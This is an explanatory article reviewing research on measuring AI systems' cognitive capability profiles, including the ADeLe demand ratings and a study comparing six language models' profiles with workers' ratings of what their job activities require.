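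The demand ratings can also explain results that seem to conflict. A 14-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek scored 90.5% on GSM8K, 61.8% on OlymMATH Easy, 59.1% on GPQA and 13.3% on OlymMATH Hard, although all four are supposed to test reasoning. Its ability in quantitative reasoning was 4.5. A typical GSM8K item has a demand of only 2 on that scale, while OlymMATH Hard items reach 4 or 5 on some of the reasoning scales. GPQA requires less reasoning than OlymMATH Easy but also requires scientific knowledge, which helps explain why the model did slightly worse on GPQA.

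Across the 15 models, knowledge depended mostly on model size. Models trained to reason before answering were better at logic and mathematics, as expected, and also at understanding what people think and want, though this last result is based on only about 300 items.

Unlike a measurement layout, this method estimates each ability separately. For each level on a scale, it uses only items whose demands on every other scale are no higher than that level. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab showed in *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* that this can attribute a failure to the wrong ability. If a model that is excellent at mathematics but knows almost no natural science fails an item with a demand of 4 in mathematics and 3 in natural science, the method counts the failure against mathematics and ignores it when estimating natural science. In the supplement to their paper, Zhou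 and colleagues accept that their estimates depend on how demands are combined in the items they used. A profile therefore depends more on the test than the Llama example suggests.

### Predicting results on unfamiliar tasks

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the demand ratings could predict which items a model would get right. For each of the 15 models, they trained an assessor on the 18 ratings plus a measure of how hard the answer was to guess. They compared it with two assessors that used the question's text instead. One was a fine-tuned language model, and the other used word embeddings, which represent the meanings of words as numbers.

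The scores below are averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones. They show how often an assessor predicts a higher chance of success for an item the model got right than for one it got wrong, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Assessor | Familiar tasks | Unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Fine-tuned language model | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Word embeddings | 0.81 | 0.74 |

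The demand ratings were no better than the fine-tuned model on familiar tasks, but they did slightly better on unfamiliar ones. When the researchers left out whole benchmarks, the score for demand ratings fell to 0.75, and the scores for the other two assessors fell much further. The demand ratings also gave more accurate probabilities. On unfamiliar tasks, their predicted success rates were off by about 2 percentage points on average, compared with 7.5 for the fine-tuned model.

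These results are good evidence for the ratings but weaker evidence for the capability profiles, because the assessors did not use the profiles. An assessor can predict well from an item's demands even if the model's estimated abilities are wrong.

Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the study for general readers, gives an accuracy of about 88% on new tasks for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. This seems to be a misreading of the scores for the two models on familiar tasks, which were 0.88 and 0.87. Those scores are not percentages of correct predictions, and on unfamiliar tasks they were 0.85 and 0.84.

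The scales also need harder items. No item is rated above 5, so any ability estimate above 5 is an extrapolation. To extrapolate, Zhou and colleagues assumed that success falls to zero by level 20, and gave that assumption half the weight in fitting each curve. The Policy Lab's analysis of 21 models found that the best ones had already passed level 5 on every scale. Zhou and colleagues, who call themselves the ADeLe Team, acknowledge that much more powerful models and agents have appeared since they developed the first version of ADeLe in early 2025. That version also covers only text, so it doesn't test how well a system uses software or works through a long task with tools.

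## Comparing AI capability profiles with the needs of work

An employer who knows an AI system's capabilities still needs to know what the work requires. In August 2026 Prunty and colleagues, with Tešić as second author, published a method for comparing the two. They estimated the capabilities of six language models from test results and asked workers which capabilities matter most in their jobs. They combined the estimates with the workers' answers into a *suitability score*, a comparative measure of how well a system's profile fits what matters in a work activity. The consulting firm Accenture supported the study.

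Researchers usually estimate AI's effect on jobs by asking experts or language models whether AI could do a particular task, or by looking at what people already use AI for. Prunty and colleagues think neither method is suitable for deciding where to deploy AI, because opinions about AI go out of date with each new model and data on use only cover what today's systems already do. Workers know what their own work requires, even if they may not know what AI can do, and those requirements change much more slowly than AI does.

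### From test items to eight capabilities

The researchers started with 18 capabilities from psychology and cognitive science. They chose basic abilities that employers take for granted in people, such as object permanence, and left out specialist skills. They wrote a rubric for each capability, with demand levels from 0 to 5. In the rubric for understanding other people's minds, solving a Sudoku alone is level 0. Level 1 includes recognising that someone hitting a coconut with a rock wants the food inside.

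Two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash, then used the rubrics to rate items from 22 existing benchmarks. Their ratings hardly correlated on two capabilities: attention and inhibitory control, and remembering to carry out a plan. The researchers dropped both capabilities. On the other 16, the correlations ranged from 0.38 to 0.81. Removing items with invalid ratings left 19,535.

Hard items tend to require many capabilities at once, so Prunty and colleagues merged capabilities whose demands rose and fell together across the items, leaving eight. Planning, procedural memory (knowing how to do a learned task), imagining outcomes and spatial reasoning became a single capability, so the profiles can't distinguish a model that plans well but navigates badly from one with the opposite strengths.

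To estimate each model's levels, the researchers used a measurement layout. For every capability that an item requires, it calculates a margin:

m = c − D

Here *c* is the logarithm of the model's capability and *D* is the item's demand level. If the item has only one demand, the layout adds a constant α to the margin (the same α for all six models) and converts the total to a chance of success with the logistic function. When α is zero, a margin of 1 gives a 73% chance and a margin of −1 gives 27%.

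When an item has several demands, the layout combines the margins with a "soft minimum", which gives more weight to whichever capability falls furthest short. Suppose a model is 3 levels above one demand and 1 level below another. Its chance of success would be 73% using a plain average of the margins, 27% using the weaker capability alone, and 42% using the soft minimum.

### Testing the method on simulated agents

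Prunty and colleagues first tried the method on 20 simulated agents whose capability levels they had set. The correlation between the true and estimated levels ranged from 0.76 to 0.92, depending on the capability.

The researchers simulated the agents with the same equations they used to analyse them. They acknowledge that the simulation therefore shows that the method can recover a profile if the equations are right, but not that the equations describe real models. They also chose the strength of the soft minimum that gave the best compromise in recovering the simulated profiles. It is still an open question whether real tasks combine demands in this way.

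Another limitation is that the simulated agents' levels all lay between 1.1 and 4.6, while 18 of the 48 levels estimated for the real models fall outside that range. These include five of the six levels for factual memory, the highest capability in the results, and five of the six for object permanence, the lowest.

### Six models with similar profiles

The table gives the average level for the six models, along with the levels of the most accurate model and one of the weaker ones.

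| Capability | Six-model average | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic memory (facts) | 5.6 | 6.3 | 5.7 |
| Social cognition | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.2 |
| Language | 4.0 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| Information integration and control | 3.7 | 4.9 | 2.2 |
| Episodic memory (past events) | 3.2 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| Action planning and simulation | 2.0 | 4.3 | 0.0 |
| Instrumental reasoning (causes and uses of things) | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
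| Object permanence | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Prunty and colleagues concluded that current models are strong in knowledge, language and social understanding, and weak in reasoning about objects and actions. The two best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, differed from the others mostly in their better planning and control of information.

The differences between capabilities in the table are harder to interpret than they look, because the scales don't share a unit. The researchers don't assume that a level 4 demand on one capability is as hard as a level 4 demand on another, so the gap between 5.6 and 0.3 depends partly on how they wrote the rubrics. The raw results support the general pattern, but the gap is smaller. The models got 46% of the items involving object permanence right, compared with 59% of the items involving factual memory. Nearly all the items involved factual memory.

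Some individual estimates are also surprising. GPT-4o-mini got only 49% of the items right, yet it has the highest estimated level of instrumental reasoning of the six models. That puts it above o4-mini, which was trained to reason before answering and got 62% right. GPT-4o-mini may really be strong at instrumental reasoning, but most items require both planning and instrumental reasoning, so the method may have attributed too many of the model's failures to planning and too few to instrumental reasoning.

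### What workers said their jobs require

Prunty and colleagues received 539 questionnaires from employees of participating companies and people recruited online. They kept 410, excluding those from people who didn't finish, scored below half on a quiz about the capabilities, or took under ten minutes. The respondents worked in six areas: warehousing, manufacturing and repair, data and programming, administration, customer service and marketing, and hospitality and sales.

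Each person picked the five most important activities in their job from a list of 18, such as researching, checking and managing people. For each activity, they imagined equipping a robot helper, chose the five capabilities it would need most, and divided 100 points among those five.

The answers were similar across jobs. Planning, factual memory, working memory, language and procedural memory received the most points in nearly every activity. Warehouse workers gave about 2 points more than average to spatial reasoning, and hospitality and sales staff gave a similar amount extra to understanding other people's minds. The similarity reflects what workers consider important, but the study's design also made it likely, because the researchers deliberately chose basic capabilities and broad activities that occur in many jobs.

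### Suitability scores

The points become weights that add up to 1, and the suitability score *S* is a weighted average of the model's capabilities on the logarithmic scale:

log S = Σ w<sub>k</sub> · c<sub>k</sub>

Suppose a model has a level of 5.6 in knowledge and 2.0 in planning, close to the six-model averages. It scores 4.5 on an activity with weights of 0.7 for knowledge and 0.3 for planning, and 3.1 if the weights are reversed.

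Gemini 3.1 Pro came first for all 18 activities, and Gemini 3 Flash came second. Prunty and colleagues also tried other ways of combining the capabilities, from putting more emphasis on the weakest to letting a single strength dominate. Gemini 3.1 Pro still came first for 17 activities at every setting, and lost first place in administration only at the most extreme setting.

The profiles were therefore no more useful than a single overall ranking for choosing the best of these models. Ranking the models by accuracy on the test items gives the same top two, Gemini 3.1 Pro (73%) and Gemini 3 Flash (68%). Workers weighted the capabilities so similarly across activities that each of the 18 scores was nearly the same weighted average.

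The profiles made more difference lower in the ranking. GPT-4o-mini was fifth in accuracy but led the four weaker models on building rapport, because it did well on language and social cognition. At the top, Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over Gemini 3 Flash comes mainly from planning, and Flash is slightly ahead in episodic memory and information control. An activity that depended heavily on those two capabilities and hardly at all on planning could reverse the order, but none of the 18 activities fit that description.

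### Choosing activities for AI

An employer may be more interested in which activities to give to AI than in which model to buy, and overall accuracy can't help with the first choice. On average, the six models were best suited to administration and researching, and least suited to long-term planning and using physical tools.

These comparisons are less reliable than the ranking of models. If the planning rubric had rated every item that requires planning one level higher, each model's planning level would rise by about 1. For any one activity, all the models' scores would rise by the same amount, so their order wouldn't change. But scores would rise more for activities that depend on planning than for others. In the example above, the scores of 4.5 and 3.1 would become 4.8 and 3.8. The order of the activities therefore depends on how strict the rubrics are relative to each other.

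To decide where to deploy AI first, Prunty and colleagues multiplied each activity's suitability by how important workers considered it. Researching, administration and data analysis ranked highest. The paper describes importance as an average over all workers, with 5 points for a person's top activity, 1 for their fifth and 0 for any they didn't choose. On that measure, researching scores 1.35 and problem solving 2.04. But the published priorities imply a score of about 3.3 for researching, which would fit an average over only the people who chose it. If importance were calculated as described, problem solving would rise from 11th place to about second.

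The researchers also showed how a single organisation could use the method. At "Company X", which supplied 35 questionnaires, communicating and researching looked like the best opportunities for AI. Problem solving and computer use were important, but the models were less suited to them. The researchers counted an activity as suitable if it scored above the median, so half the activities would count as suitable even if the models were bad at all of them.

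### Importance and demand

The workers rated how important each capability is, not how much of it the work demands, so a suitability score isn't a probability of success. Language may be the most important capability both for a receptionist and for a lawyer drafting a contract, and if their weights were the same, a model would get the same score for both. Prunty and colleagues accept this and recommend using the scores to choose what to pilot, much as an employer might use an aptitude test to shortlist candidates who will still have a probationary period.

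The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that studies economic policy, has a measure that addresses this more directly by comparing the level AI has reached on each capability with the level an occupation requires, so it can show where AI falls short. Tešić's research on AI and jobs at Cambridge was a collaboration with the OECD and occupational psychologists, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence.

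Prunty and colleagues would like to measure demand too, by applying their rubrics to real work tasks. This would put the needs of work on the same scale as the models' capabilities. But it would require a collection of such tasks to rate, and for most jobs none exists.

Rating the tasks would also rely less on workers' insight into their own thinking. People rarely notice that they are using object permanence, and few respondents chose it. The answers were least consistent for some of the capabilities on which the models are weak. For causal reasoning and for recognising what things can be used for, the importance ratings from company employees and online respondents were not positively correlated across activities. The researchers attribute such disagreement mainly to how few people chose these capabilities.

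Even a perfect account of what a task demands of people might not apply to AI. In an example from Prunty and colleagues, people rely on planning and procedural memory to program, while AI systems often succeed by matching statistical patterns. The scoring formula can partly allow for this by letting strengths make up for weaknesses. But Prunty and colleagues concede that only results from deployments can show where human requirements are misleading for AI.

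### Language models as raters

Prunty and colleagues argue that using language models to rate the items on which language models are tested isn't circular, because the rater only applies a rubric written by human experts and its own capabilities aren't being assessed. GPT-4o's capabilities weren't assessed, but Gemini 3 Flash was both a rater and one of the six models tested.

This overlap doesn't mean that the ratings favoured the model. A model can rate a problem as needing a lot of planning without being able to solve it, and the researchers averaged that model's ratings with GPT-4o's. A larger concern is that both raters may make the same mistakes. Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o's ratings with people's, but on different rubrics. Prunty and colleagues report agreement only between the two language models, so a sample of human ratings would be useful.

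### Text-only tests and newer models

The test items were mainly text, and the models answered them without tools. This limits what the results show about activities such as checking, which includes inspecting products and was especially important to warehouse and manufacturing workers. Prunty and colleagues note that systems that otherwise seem highly capable can still be unreliable at perceiving and acting in visually complex surroundings, and a text-only test would miss such failures.

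Testing models without tools can instead make a weakness look more serious than it is. Prunty and colleagues point out that software that keeps track of what is happening in the background can effectively supply object permanence. They see both problems as limitations of current tests that better benchmarks could fix, which seems fair.

The six models are also well behind the frontier of December 2026, which includes GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. The test may be too easy to measure these newer models well, since no item requires level 5 of any merged capability, and few require level 4. Adding them would also require re-estimating every profile, because a model's overall level is only meaningful relative to the other models in the same analysis.

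Updating the profiles would still leave the main gap in the evidence, which is that nobody has compared the suitability scores with results at work. Researchers could have several models do samples of the 18 activities and check whether the scores predict the quality of the output better than accuracy does. The test could show that the profiles are useful only if it included models with different strengths and activities with different requirements.

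### Profiles for people

Prunty and colleagues would also like to give people some of the same test items, so that employers could compare human and AI profiles directly. Each person could do only a limited number of items, but the results might show which tasks are best done by people, by AI or by the two together.

This is related to the "reverse Turing test". Alan Turing's test checks whether a machine can pass for a human in conversation. Villegas Moreno, Calcagno and Broestl, in *From Imitation to Insight*, describe a proposal from a Cambridge conference to test how well an AI system justifies its decisions about dividing work between people and machines. The people affected should be able to contest those decisions, which would also have to meet standards of fairness and comply with regulations.

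Tešić, Prunty and eleven others set out their position in a May 2026 paper, *Reverse Turing tests for human-machine task suitability assessments should be profile-driven*. They reason that matching a detailed profile of a person or AI system to the demands of a task can predict where performance will fail.

### Adding propensities

An AI system may be capable of doing a job well and still tend to do it badly. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that is good at assigning staff to tasks but is biased by their age or gender, and calls such tendencies *propensities*. Prunty and Hernández-Orallo co-wrote the paper, but Tešić did not.

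Having more of a capability should never make a system less likely to succeed, but a propensity can be too strong or too weak. For instance, a system might have to choose between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500, which are worth $10, $15 and $5 on average. A system that is too cautious will take the $10, and a reckless one will try for the $500.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore gave each item a lower limit *l* and an upper limit *u* for the propensity θ:

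P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ))

Here σ is the logistic function, *a* controls how steep the two sides are, and *A* scales the peak to 1. The chance of success is highest midway between the limits and about 50% at each. The researchers pushed language models towards one extreme or the other on four propensities, including risk aversion and the tendency to answer questions without knowing the answer. Propensities estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on new tasks, and combining them with capabilities gave better predictions than using either alone.

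Prunty and colleagues expect propensities such as persistence and risk tolerance to matter more in choosing AI systems as those systems become capable of most tasks. They could not simply add propensities to the current suitability score, because increasing anything with a positive weight always raises the score. Each propensity would need a target range for each activity, which a questionnaire about importance can't provide.
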